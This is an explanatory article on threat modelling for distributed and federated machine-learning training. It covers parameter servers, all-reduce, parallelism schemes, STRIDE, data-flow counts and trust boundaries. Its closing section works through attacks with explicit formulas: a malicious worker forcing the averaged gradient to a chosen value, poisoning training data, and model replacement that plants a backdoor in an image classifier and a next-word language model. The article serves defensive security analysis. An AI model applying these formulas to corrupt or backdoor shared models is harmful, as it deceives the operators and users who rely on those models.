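# Threat Modelling of Distributed Training Platforms

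## Training on one machine, training on many, and the basic terms of security

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. A computer compares the model's outputs with examples, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. When the model or the data are too large for one computer, engineers spread the work over several, which is called distributed training. For example, Meta trained its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*.

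Threat modelling means working out in advance what in a system is worth attacking and how someone might attack it. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual approach, which is to list the valuable things in the system and then identify the threats and weaknesses that affect each one. For a training platform, this requires knowing what the machines send one another, and the arithmetic of a single training step determines most of that.

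### One gradient step

Write $w$ for the parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some examples. The gradient $g$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. To lower the loss, the computer moves $w$ a short way against the gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient $g$ from a small batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most modern variants also keep running statistics for each parameter, which are called the optimizer state.

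A model with one parameter, $w$, predicts a target $y$ from an input $x$ as $wx$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$. The gradient for one example is $(wx-y)\,x$. Suppose $w = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$, and the data consist of three examples $(x, y)$: (1, 3), (2, 5) and (1, 2). Their gradients are −2, −6 and −1, with mean −3. The step takes $w$ from 1 to 1.3, and the average loss falls from about 2.33 to 1.52.

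### The same step with workers and a parameter server

Now give each example to a different machine. These machines are the workers, and a further machine, the parameter server, holds $w$. With $n$ workers, one step goes like this:

1. Each worker pulls the current $w$ from the server.
2. Worker $i$ computes a gradient $g_i$ on its own share of the data.
3. Each worker pushes its $g_i$ to the server.
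4. The server combines them and changes the model:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

With three workers, A, B and C, the server receives −2, −6 and −1, averages them to −3 and sets $w$ to 1.3, as the single machine did. The results match because each worker holds the same number of examples. If worker B held twice as many as each of the others, its gradient would need twice the weight. The value a worker sends is called its update, and the formula that combines the updates, here the mean, is called the aggregation rule.

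Two papers gave this design its standard form. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described DistBelief, Google's system for training neural networks on thousands of ordinary processors. Its parameter server was split across many machines, so with ten shards, each one stored and updated a tenth of the parameters. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (Li, Andersen and colleagues, 2014) turned the idea into a general framework. It added a scheduler that assigns tasks to the workers and a server manager that tracks which servers are alive and which parameters each one holds. Workers communicate only with servers, never with each other. The servers in this framework sum the gradients instead of averaging them, which makes the result $n$ times larger, but a smaller learning rate cancels this factor.

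The design suits models in which each example uses few parameters. To train a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, a worker needs the parameter for a given word only if an advertisement in its share of the data contains that word. In their own data, Li and colleagues found that each worker needed 7.8% of the parameters with 100 workers and 0.15% with 10,000.

Training can be synchronous or asynchronous. In synchronous training, the server changes $w$ only after every worker has reported. In asynchronous training, it applies each gradient on arrival, so some gradients are stale, meaning they were computed at an earlier value of $w$. Suppose A's −2 arrives first and the server moves $w$ from 1 to 1.2. B's −6 then moves it to 1.8, but B computed that gradient at $w = 1$. At 1.2, its gradient would have been −5.2. Dean and colleagues chose asynchronous training because a single failed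 machine delays a whole synchronous job. They conceded that theory offered little assurance for models like theirs, though the method worked remarkably well in practice.

The choice between synchronous and asynchronous training also affects security. In their survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) note that synchronous training is easier to analyse but vulnerable to anyone who can slow down one participant. They note that asynchronous training brings a risk of replayed messages and makes it harder to trace odd behaviour to its source. Where late updates are normal, a replayed message looks much like an update from a slow worker.

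### All-reduce, and models too large for one machine

Workers can also do without a server. In an all-reduce, they sum their gradients among themselves and each ends up with the total. A, B and C start with gradients of −2, −6 and −1; all three finish with −9, divide by three and move their own copies of $w$ to 1.3. A common method has two stages. In the first, reduce-scatter, each worker collects the sum for one slice of the gradient. In the second, all-gather, the workers pass the summed slices around until each has all of them. Engineers call such group operations collective communication.

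*Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) points out that an all-reduce gives the same result as collecting the values in one place and broadcasting the sum, as a parameter server does. The choice between them changes which machines must be trusted, but not the mathematics of training. Dang and colleagues observe that a parameter server concentrates trust in one place, which makes it an obvious target. All-reduce removes that target, but the group must still know who its members are, protect the traffic between them and cope with a member that misbehaves.

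As described so far, both arrangements use data parallelism, in which every worker holds the whole model and a different part of the data. A large language model does not fit on one GPU, so engineers also use model parallelism, in which they split the model across workers in one or more of several ways.

- Pipeline parallelism gives consecutive layers to consecutive workers. Each passes its intermediate results, the activations, forward to the next, and gradients come back the other way.
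- Tensor parallelism divides the calculation inside a single layer, so the workers must combine partial results before that layer is finished.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised sub-networks. Different workers hold different experts.
- Context parallelism splits one long text among workers.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) falls between data and model parallelism. Each worker permanently stores only a slice of the weights. *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training* (Wan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a worker gathers the rest of a layer's weights from the others just before it needs that layer and discards them afterwards. Every worker therefore receives all of the weights during training, although none stores the complete model.

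NVIDIA's *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) summarizes the drawbacks of each method. Plain data parallelism uses extra memory because it copies the parameters to every GPU, tensor parallelism and FSDP require extra communication, and pipeline parallelism leaves GPUs idle while the pipeline fills and drains.

### Which arrangement runs where

In 2025 and 2026, clusters that train large language models mostly rely on collective communication and combine several kinds of parallelism. Wan and colleagues trace the shift to the arrival of uniform GPU clusters with fast links, which suited ring-shaped all-reduce algorithms and NVIDIA's communication library NCCL. Sharded variants run the two halves of an all-reduce, reduce-scatter and all-gather, as separate operations. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which communication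 took 22% to 47% of each training iteration for two older models under tensor parallelism.

Published training configurations combine several kinds of parallelism. Llama 3 405B used tensor, pipeline, context and data parallelism. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent model trained with sixteen pipeline stages and eight-way expert parallelism on 1,024 and later 1,536 H200 GPUs. The model's developers used no tensor parallelism because memory sufficed without it. The choice also depends on the hardware. In the benchmark settings of *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 runs with two-way tensor parallelism on 1,024 H100 GPUs and with none on 256 newer GB300s. Laboratories that don't publish their configurations may do things differently.

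Parameter servers are still used, most clearly in recommendation, where a model keeps a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item. *CS3* (2026) describes an online recommender that uses a parameter server to update and synchronise its parameters, including the per-user embeddings. These models are so large that they have to be split. *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (2025) mentions an advertising model of up to 3.2 trillion parameters, over 98% of them in embedding tables that need more than five terabytes. Many large recommenders now divide the tables among the workers themselves and copy the remaining layers to each worker, the arrangement that *NestPipe* (2026) describes. *TurboGR* (2026) updates the embeddings asynchronously and everything else synchronously.

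Recent papers also use "parameter server" for a machine that only distributes finished weights. In *StaleFlow* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning, the server passes new weights from the workers that train a model to the workers that generate its practice answers. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025), it passes them to the machines that serve users. An intruder on such a server could alter the model that others receive but would find no individual gradients there. Anyone modelling threats therefore has to check what a given "parameter server" stores.

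Researchers have also tried to bring the older design back for language models. Wan and colleagues note that texts of very different lengths leave some GPUs waiting for others, so they let each GPU fetch weights and push gradients when it is ready, with every GPU acting as both worker and server. They report speedups of up to 36%, though on at most 32 GPUs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is closer to the 2012 design. Independent groups of machines train asynchronously, and a central synchroniser reconciles their parameters. Model quality held up when its developers subjected the system to continuous hardware failures, but the test provides little evidence about how the system would handle machines that send false numbers.

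### Clusters, federated learning and the open internet

In the clusters described so far, one organisation owns everything. It chooses the machines, stores the data and decides which worker gets which part. Federated learning changes who owns the data. The workers, called clients, are phones, sensors or institutions such as hospitals, and each keeps its own records. A server sends the current model to a selection of clients. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for several steps, and returns the change in its local copy. In an early survey, *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) presented this mainly as a gain for privacy, since raw data never leaves the client. They also warned that one malicious client can have a large effect on the shared model.

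Dang and colleagues report that federated learning is now used in settings such as healthcare, finance, industry and networks of connected devices. Unlike a cluster operator, the operator of a federated system usually cannot inspect a suspicious client's data. Honest clients also produce different updates, as a children's hospital and a cardiac clinic would, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

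In training over the open internet, outsiders contribute computing power rather than data. Avraham and colleagues report a run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on a public dataset. Volunteers joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Network links were far too slow for an all-reduce at every step, so the system used pipeline parallelism with compressed messages, and workers holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background.

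### Security terms, on a training job

Suppose a bank trains a fraud-detection model on rented machines, using the three workers and one parameter server from the example above. An asset is anything worth protecting, which in this job includes the customer records, the model weights, the updates, the passwords for the storage system, and the GPU time the bank has paid for. Security specialists usually want an asset to have confidentiality (only authorized people can read it), integrity (nobody has improperly altered it), and availability (it is there when someone needs it).

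A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit. For example, the bank's parameter server might accept gradients from any machine that can reach it on the network. A threat is a harmful event that could happen, such as another tenant of the same data centre sending false gradients and ruining the model. That tenant would be exploiting the server's vulnerability, and would have to find another method if the server verified every sender.

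An entry point is a place where an attacker can put in data, code or commands, or read something out. Examples are the network port that receives gradients, the folder from which the workers load their training files, the web page where staff start jobs, and the site from which the machines download software packages. Together, the entry points make up the attack surface, which tends to grow with each additional worker.

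A trust boundary is a line between two parts of a system where one should not accept what the other sends without checking it. The bank might draw one between the rented machines and everything outside them, and none among its own workers. An intruder who takes over worker C would then have the server's full trust. The update formula does not test whether $g_i$ came from real data. In federated learning, the boundary runs between the server and every client.

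Machine learning stretches these terms somewhat, because a file can pass every access check and still be an attack. Marchal and colleagues explain that a model takes its behaviour from data, so anyone who corrupts the data corrupts the model, even if every program on the platform is intact. They add that engineers cannot read a trained model for flaws as they would read ordinary code, and that there is rarely a simple rule for telling harmful training examples from harmless ones.

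Two kinds of untrustworthy party come up often in this field. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. For example, the company that rents out the bank's parameter server might aggregate every gradient correctly but secretly keep copies to learn about the bank's customers. A Byzantine party may send anything, and may coordinate with others. A Byzantine worker C could report −1 on one step, 100 on the next, and then send nothing. The term also covers accidents, so a GPU with faulty memory that returns wrong sums is Byzantine even if nobody has attacked it. Shen and colleagues draw a similar line between spectators, who can only observe the training, and participants, who can change it.

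### The six STRIDE categories

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, and its name is made up of their initials.

| Category | Meaning | Example in a training job |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger's machine registers as worker B and pushes gradients under that name |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder edits the saved weights between two training sessions |
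| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | An engineer changes the learning rate and later denies it, and the scheduler kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | Someone on the network copies the customer records as a worker loads them |
| Denial of service | Making the system slow or unusable | One worker withholds its gradient at every step, so a synchronous job stands still |
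| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond those granted | A user with permission only to submit jobs gains administrator rights over the whole cluster |

The categories overlap in practice. An attacker who steals worker B's password and uses it to push a false gradient commits spoofing, then tampering. These need different defences, because identity checks would address the spoofing but would not stop the real worker B from pushing a false gradient.

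## Parties, data flows and trust boundaries

The bank's training job had only three workers and a parameter server. A working platform also needs components to start the job, store the data and save the result, and each adds connections that an attacker might use. Threat modellers usually map these connections with a data-flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) lists the four elements of such a diagram: processes, which are any running code; data stores, such as files and databases; external entities, such as users; and data flows, which connect the other three. Modellers then draw trust boundaries across the flows.

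### The example platform

The example platform has one external entity, the user who submits a training job. Its eleven processes are a scheduler, eight workers and two parameter servers that each hold half of the model. Its two data stores hold the dataset and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which an interrupted job can resume. Interruptions are common on shared clusters. In three months of logs from one large internet company, Li and colleagues found that about a quarter of the jobs needing around 10,000 machine-hours failed, mostly because the cluster reassigned or lost their machines.

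To run a job, the user sends the training code and settings to the scheduler, which starts the workers and servers and passes on what they need. Each worker reads its share of the examples from the dataset store. At every step, it pulls both halves of the model from the servers, computes its update, and pushes half of the update to each server. From time to time, each server writes its half of the model to the checkpoint store.

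| Flow | What it carries | Number in the example | Number with $n$ workers and $s$ servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to scheduler | Training code and settings | 1 | $1$ |
| Scheduler to workers and servers | Code, settings, start and stop commands | 10 | $n + s$ |
| Dataset store to workers | Training examples | 8 | $n$ |
| Workers to servers (push) | Updates | 16 | $ns$ |
| Servers to workers (pull) | Current weights | 16 | $ns$ |
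| Servers to checkpoint store | Saved weights | 2 | $s$ |
| Total | | 53 | $2(n+1)(s+1) - 1$ |

### Counting the flows

A single training host has three flows: the job comes in, the data come in, and the checkpoint goes out. The example platform has 53. The general formula is the sum of the rows:

$$1 + (n+s) + n + 2ns + s = 2(n+1)(s+1) - 1$$

Pushes and pulls cause most of the growth in the number of flows, because every worker exchanges messages with every server. In the example, a ninth worker would add 6 flows and a third server would add 18. A platform with 100 workers and 10 servers has 2,221 flows.

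If the eight workers use an all-reduce ring, there are no servers, and each worker sends its messages to the next one. The platform then has 26 flows: one from the user, eight from the scheduler, eight from the dataset store, eight around the ring, and one from whichever worker writes the checkpoint. With $n$ workers in the ring, the platform has $3n + 2$ flows, so 100 workers give 302.

These totals depend on how much detail the diagram includes. In Li and colleagues' design, servers also copy parameters to each other so that one can take over from another, and the scheduler monitors the workers' progress. Adding two flows between the servers, eight progress reports and two flows for reloading a checkpoint would bring the example's total to 65. Counts for two platforms are therefore comparable only if both diagrams include the same kinds of flow.

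### Why the count measures exposure and not risk

Counting connections has a history in software security. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed counting a system's attack opportunities instead of its code bugs or vulnerability reports. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) developed this into a formal measure of what they call exposure in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*. They stress that a large attack surface indicates that an attacker could probably exploit existing vulnerabilities with less effort and do more damage, but does not imply that the system has many of them.

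Risk also depends on how likely each harmful event $e$ is and how bad its consequences would be:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{e} p(e)\, C(e)$$

Manadhata and colleagues estimate $C$ by dividing the damage an attacker could do through an entry point by the effort needed to gain access to it. They set every $p$ to 1 because it is hard to predict which parts of a program contain flaws. A plain count of flows gives every flow the same $C$ as well. Two of the same researchers had earlier used unweighted counts to compare four Linux versions, because they had no basis for choosing weights. Their results matched what people already believed about the relative security of those versions.

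Equal weights can still be very misleading. Manadhata and colleagues imagine one system with 1,000 entry points, each with a damage-to-effort ratio of 1, and another with a single entry point whose ratio is 999. The first has the larger measured attack surface, but intuitively it is more secure. The example platform has the same problem. The flow from the user to the scheduler is only one of 53, but it carries the code that all ten workers and servers will run, whereas a single push carries half of one worker's update for one step.

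Many of the flows are also copies of one another. All 16 pushes arrive through the same server software, so a flaw there exposes every push until it is patched, and a single patch is enough. An intruder on one worker gains access to the six flows that start or end there, compared with 18 for an intruder on a parameter server.

The count is most useful for comparing versions of the same platform. Manadhata and colleagues show that, all else being equal, a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks. This would apply if the operator added a ninth worker and raised the total from 53 to 59 flows. A ring with 26 flows is not necessarily half as risky as the design with 53, because the two designs give different machines access to different assets.

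### Which party can read or alter what

In their threat analysis for the EU-funded research project SPATIAL (deliverable D1.2), Marchal and colleagues compare centralised training, in which one server stores the data and trains the model, with distributed training and federated learning. For each architecture, they first identify who has access to the assets. The following table extends their analysis to the scheduler and the checkpoint store, which they do not treat as separate parties. "Read" and "alter" refer to what a party could do with its ordinary permissions, before any cryptographic protection.

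| Architecture | Party | Data | Updates | Weights | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Data source | Read and alter its own contribution | None | None | None |
| Centralised | Central server | Read and alter all | Read and alter all | Read and alter all | Read and alter all |
| Distributed | Data source | Read and alter its own contribution | None | None | None |
| Distributed | Dataset store | Read and alter all | None | None | None |
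| Distributed | Scheduler | Indirectly, through the code it sends | Indirectly, through the code it sends | Indirectly, through the code it sends | Read and alter all |
| Distributed | Worker | Read its share, sometimes all; alter its own copy | Read and alter its own | Read all; alter through its updates | Read and alter its own copy |
| Distributed | Parameter server | None in the example; all in some designs | Read and alter those for its part of the model | Read and alter its part | Read and alter its own copy |
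| Distributed | Checkpoint store | None | None | Read and alter saved copies | None |
| Federated | Client | Read and alter its own | Read and alter its own | Read all; alter through its updates | Read and alter its own copy |
| Federated | Server | None directly | Read and alter all | Read and alter all | Read and alter its own; often supplies the clients' training program |

Published accounts disagree about whether a parameter server can read the training data because they differ on which machine divides it among the workers. Marchal and colleagues write that the server can read the data, and Shen and colleagues argue that it must be able to, because it has to divide the dataset. In the system of Li and colleagues, however, the scheduler tells the workers to load their data, and the servers hold only parameters. An operator who has the scheduler or the dataset store divide the data can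 keep raw records off the parameter servers, although the updates may still reveal something about those records.

Sources also disagree about how much data an intruder on one worker can read. Marchal and colleagues argue that under data parallelism, the intruder gets only a subset. But *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey that contrasts federated learning with datacentre training, describes datacentre workers as able to read any part of the dataset. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the permissions. If eight workers use the same password for the dataset store, an intruder on one of them can read everything, but if each worker has permission to read only its own eighth, the intruder gets only that eighth.

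That limit holds only while the shares stay the same. Suppose the platform reshuffles the data at random before each pass and gives every worker a new eighth. After $k$ passes, an intruder who has stayed on one worker has seen an expected fraction of

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^k$$

which is 49% after five passes and 74% after ten. The operator can keep the leak small by fixing the shares, by making only one pass, or by detecting the intruder early.

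The table's entry for code matters most in federated learning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a typical process in which clients download the current weights and a training program from the server. The server cannot read the clients' records directly, but it chooses the code that processes them. A malicious operator could write a program that hides records in the updates. The clients' privacy therefore depends on someone checking the program, or on the device restricting what the program can do.

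### The SPATIAL comparison of training architectures

After setting out who has access to what, Marchal and colleagues look for three groups of vulnerabilities in each architecture. Algorithmic vulnerabilities come from the way models learn, supply-chain vulnerabilities from third-party software libraries and ready-made models, and deployment vulnerabilities from the machines that run the training. Marchal and colleagues then discuss how effective and likely the corresponding attacks are.

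In their account, centralised training involves the fewest parties, and only the central server has access to the model. But an intruder on that server gets all the data at once and can replace the finished model. They rate a malicious storage platform as a bigger threat than a malicious data source, because the platform can modify the whole dataset rather than just one contribution. They also expect a properly secured service from a reputable cloud company to be well protected already.

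An attacker can poison the data in distributed training by the same routes as in centralized training, and also through the workers. More machines hold training data, so a leak is more likely, though a leak from one worker exposes less data than a leak from the central server. In federated learning, the server doesn't hold the training data. But many clients are untrusted, each receives a copy of the model that it could pass on, and the server or another client may be able to infer a client's data from what it receives.

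Marchal and colleagues conclude that no architecture is better for security, and that each offers a different trade-off between security, privacy and performance. They rely on expert judgement, describing threats as bigger, moderate or likely without measuring how often attacks happen or how much damage they cause. Their reasoning supports the conclusion better for some pairs of architectures than for others.

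When a centralised and a distributed platform belong to the same firm and use the same data, the centralised one looks safer for confidentiality and integrity. The distributed platform's workers add poisoning routes. A breach of one worker exposes less data only if that worker cannot read the whole dataset. Even then, an intruder in the dataset store gets everything, so the worst case is no better. The SPATIAL recommendation to keep the number of parties to the required minimum also favours the centralised platform. Distribution does help with availability, because a data-parallel platform can ignore a worker that stops responding.

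The conclusion is more convincing when centralised training is compared with federated learning. If hospitals keep their records and send only model updates, they are better protected from the central operator, but the operator becomes more vulnerable to the hospitals. Someone who mainly distrusts the operator would therefore prefer federated learning, while someone who mainly distrusts the participants would prefer centralised training.

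Marchal and colleagues treat federated learning as a single case, which weakens some of their arguments. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* separates two forms of it. Cross-device learning uses phones and similar devices, of which there may be billions, and typically selects between 50 and 5,000 for each round. Cross-silo learning involves perhaps 2 to 100 organisations, each with a known identity. Marchal and colleagues argue that losing a client does little harm because the server can easily pick another from a large pool, which is true for phones but not for a group of eight hospitals. Their view that some clients are probably malicious is also more plausible for a million phones than for eight hospitals. However, a server can keep a record of each hospital's past behaviour, which is harder with phones because each typically takes part only once and has no identifier the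 server could recognise.

Comparing the risks from software libraries in distributed and federated training requires weighing likelihood against damage. Workers in a distributed platform are likely to use the same training library, so a compromised copy would affect all of them. Federated clients typically choose their own libraries, which makes it more likely that at least one client has a compromised one. For example, if each of eight clients independently had a 1% chance of choosing a compromised library, the chance of at least one such client would be 7.7%. A library shared by eight workers would have only a 1% chance of being compromised, but all eight would be affected. Deciding which arrangement is safer therefore requires an estimate of how much damage one compromised client can do.

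Their claim that federated learning is the only training architecture that exposes data to inference from updates does not hold for the example platform. The claim makes sense if the parameter server in a distributed platform can already read the data and has nothing to infer. In the example, the parameter servers cannot read the dataset, so a curious operator of one would have the same motive as the operator of a federated server to infer the data from updates.

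### Where the trust boundaries fall

Dang and colleagues' central security question is where trust boundaries arise and what information crosses them. The answer depends heavily on ownership. In the table below, the firm that rents machines keeps both data stores in its own building and rents everything the processes run on. In the last column, eight institutions each own one worker and the data it reads, and a coordinator owns the rest. Eight local stores replace the shared dataset store, but the total stays at 53.

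| Flows | Total | Crossing a boundary: one firm | Crossing: rented machines | Crossing: eight institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to scheduler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scheduler to workers and servers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Data to workers | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Pushes and pulls | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Servers to checkpoint store | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All flows | 53 | 1 | 11 | 41 |

When one firm runs everything, the outer boundary lies between the user and the scheduler, since permission to submit a job should not give the user control of the cluster. This single boundary makes the platform look safer than it is, because insiders are already on the trusted side. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) sorts attackers on language models by their access, and includes an insider with privileged access to parts of the training pipeline, such as the data, the training code or the weights. To limit the damage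 such an insider could do, the firm would need further boundaries around each store and between its teams.

One of these inner boundaries may run through the parameter servers. Li and colleagues designed their system so that several groups of workers, each with its own set of parameters, could share the same servers. If the groups belong to teams with different permissions, the servers must check which team is asking for which parameters. The contents of the dataset store also need checking, even though the firm owns the disks, because many records may come from customers or public websites. *Can Open Be Too Open?* lists a further attacker, a malicious developer who controls the data, the training pipeline and the released weights. Boundaries inside the platform cannot stop this attacker, so the model's users would have to protect themselves.

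With rented machines, the 11 flows that cross the trust boundary are the user's job, the data sent to the workers, and the checkpoints sent back. If the firm moves its stores into the same cloud, only one flow crosses, but the cloud provider then holds the entire dataset and every saved model. A data-flow diagram has no arrow between a program and the computer it runs on, so the modeller has to add the provider by drawing a boundary around each rented host.

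How the firm must defend that boundary depends on how far it trusts the provider. Dang and colleagues note that a provider may be trusted, honest-but-curious or partly compromised. A firm that trusts its provider can concentrate on the other customers who share the hardware. If the provider is honest-but-curious, encrypting the messages between machines is not enough, because an ordinary worker has to decrypt the data before it can compute a gradient. The SPATIAL point about reputable cloud services offers some reassurance about break-ins, but it does not help a customer who is worried about the provider itself.

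Several institutions can also train a model together over the public internet. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes a parameter server in the cloud that holds the authoritative copy of a language model, while clients at different sites push changes to it and pull new versions. Each institution has its own trust boundary, with everyone else outside it. In the example, a hospital with one worker has five flows across its boundary. The job and the two halves of the model come in, and the two halves of its update go out. The hospital has to check the code it receives and consider what its updates reveal. The coordinator has 40 flows to and from the hospitals, including 16 incoming pushes that it cannot compare with the records used to produce them.

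A ring would reduce the crossings to 18 of 26, but each hospital would then send partial sums to another hospital instead of sending its update to the coordinator. Marchal and colleagues consider the risk of data inference greater when clients exchange their local models directly, since a client may not trust many of the others. Fewer crossings therefore do not make the ring safer for the hospitals.

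The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses a way to avoid most of these exchanges. The institutions send their raw data to one central machine, which trains the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the hardware meant to hide the data even from the machine's operator. In theory, only the trained model leaves the TEE. The survey presents this as simpler than federated learning, which adds communication, gives lower accuracy, and does not guarantee that clients contribute genuine data or compute correctly.

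Training centrally on hospital records inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) would provide much of the confidentiality that leads institutions to choose federated learning. The SPATIAL comparison of training architectures does not include this option. It would move the trust boundary from the hospital's network to the edge of the protected hardware, but a hospital could still send false records across that boundary. The institutions would also have to trust the hardware and, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes about servers that use TEEs, know and trust the exact code that runs inside.

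## Worker nodes: poisoned updates and robust aggregation

An intruder on one of the example platform's eight workers can push a false gradient under that worker's name. The damage depends largely on the aggregation rule, and the usual rule, taking the mean, offers no protection.

### How one worker controls the mean

Suppose an attacker controls one of $n$ workers and wants the average gradient to equal some value $u$. If the other workers' gradients add up to $S$, the attacker sends

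$$n\,u - S$$

The server adds this to $S$, which leaves $n\,u$, and dividing by $n$ gives $u$. If seven workers send 1 and the attacker's target is −1, the attacker sends 8 × (−1) − 7 = −15. The mean is then (7 − 15)/8 = −1, and the server moves the parameter the wrong way. The median of the eight values is still 1. The attacker repeats the calculation for each parameter in a model with millions of them.

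*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that any weighted sum of the gradients has this weakness if every worker's weight is nonzero. A worker with a smaller weight can compensate by sending a larger gradient. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to identify the attacker.

To hit $u$ exactly, the attacker must know the aggregation rule, the number of workers and the sum of the other gradients in the current step. Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows all of this. An intruder on one worker of the example platform would not see the other pushes but could make a good guess at their sum. The worker pulls the weights before and after every step, so under plain SGD with a known learning rate, the intruder can calculate the last average and subtract its own contribution. Small errors hardly matter.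 If the other gradients add up to 7.8 instead of 7, the mean is −0.9 instead of −1. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need an estimate, because any huge number will work.

A ring all-reduce gives the attacker better information because partial sums pass from worker to worker. The last worker to add its share of a given slice receives the sum of all the other workers' shares before adding its own, so it has the exact $S$ needed in the formula for that slice.

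### Corrupting the data instead of the update

An attacker who can write to the dataset store but has no access to a worker can still influence the gradients by writing false records, which honest workers then use to compute them. In the one-parameter model from the first section, the gradient is $(wx-y)\,x$. At $w = 1$, a false record with $x = 1$ and $y = 16$ produces a gradient of −15, the same value the malicious worker sent. Checks on the data restrict this attacker more than they restrict a malicious worker. If the platform accepts only records with $x$ between 0 and 2 and $y$ between 0 and 5, the most negative gradient a record can produce is −6.

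For simple models, corrupting data can be as harmful as corrupting updates. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) for a form of federated learning that gives each user a personal model. Their proof requires the loss to be convex (roughly, to have a single valley) and the attacker's gradients to settle over time. It therefore doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

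*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared the two attacks on neural networks that sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Both attackers could see the current weights and had some similar data of their own, but could not see the honest examples in the current batch. Both could prepare a new attack at every step. The data attacker first calculated a harmful gradient, then searched for images that would produce something close to it. An image of this size has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the model has parameters, so an exact match may not exist.

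When 1% of the gradients were false and the server used the mean, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. This happened with both SGD and Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each step using running statistics. Poisoning images was less reliable. With SGD, poisoning 1% of the images made three out of four training runs diverge, but with Adam it only slowed training. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) ranks the two threats the same way in theory, finding that Byzantine failures harm a model's performance on new examples more than poisoned data does.

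The data attacker in this experiment could see the weights at each step, which a customer who supplies records to the bank cannot. An intruder on a worker can see them, but could send a false gradient instead of corrupting the data. Such an intruder might still prefer to corrupt the data to avoid detection. As Farhadkhani and colleagues point out, an attacker who poisons data can hand over the entire dataset and prove that it performed the expected computation. An operator who repeated the worker's computation to catch cheating would get the same results.

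### Model replacement

An operator will probably notice a ruined model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who keeps the model working normally and adds a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Federated clients send changes to the model, written $\Delta_i$ here, so the server adds them to the weights:

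$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_i \Delta_i$$

Under a plain mean, $\gamma$ is the number of clients in the round. The attacker trains a model $X$ that performs the normal task and contains the backdoor. To make the new weights equal $X$, it would have to send

$$\gamma\,(X - w) - \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_i$$

This is the earlier formula with $X - w$ as the target. The attacker does not know the sum of the honest updates, but these increasingly cancel out as the model converges, so it can drop that term and send $\gamma\,(X - w)$. For example, suppose eight clients are training a weight that currently equals 2, and the attacker, one of the eight, wants to change it to 5. The attacker sends 8 × 3 = 24. If the seven honest updates add up to 0.1, the new weight is 2 + 24.1/8, or about 5.01.

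Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on two tasks, with $\gamma = 100$ in both. For the first, they divided CIFAR-10 unequally among 100 clients, and the server selected 10 per round to train a network with 2.7 million parameters. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. For the second, 83,293 Reddit users, each with about 247 posts, trained a network with 10 million parameters to predict the next word, with 100 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a chosen word, for example to describe pasta from a certain neighbourhood as delicious.

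In both tasks, a single malicious update raised accuracy on the backdoor inputs to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest clients continued training, though even a fairly weak one in the word task lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted early in training faded faster than those planted near convergence. A client that trained on poisoned data without scaling up its update failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

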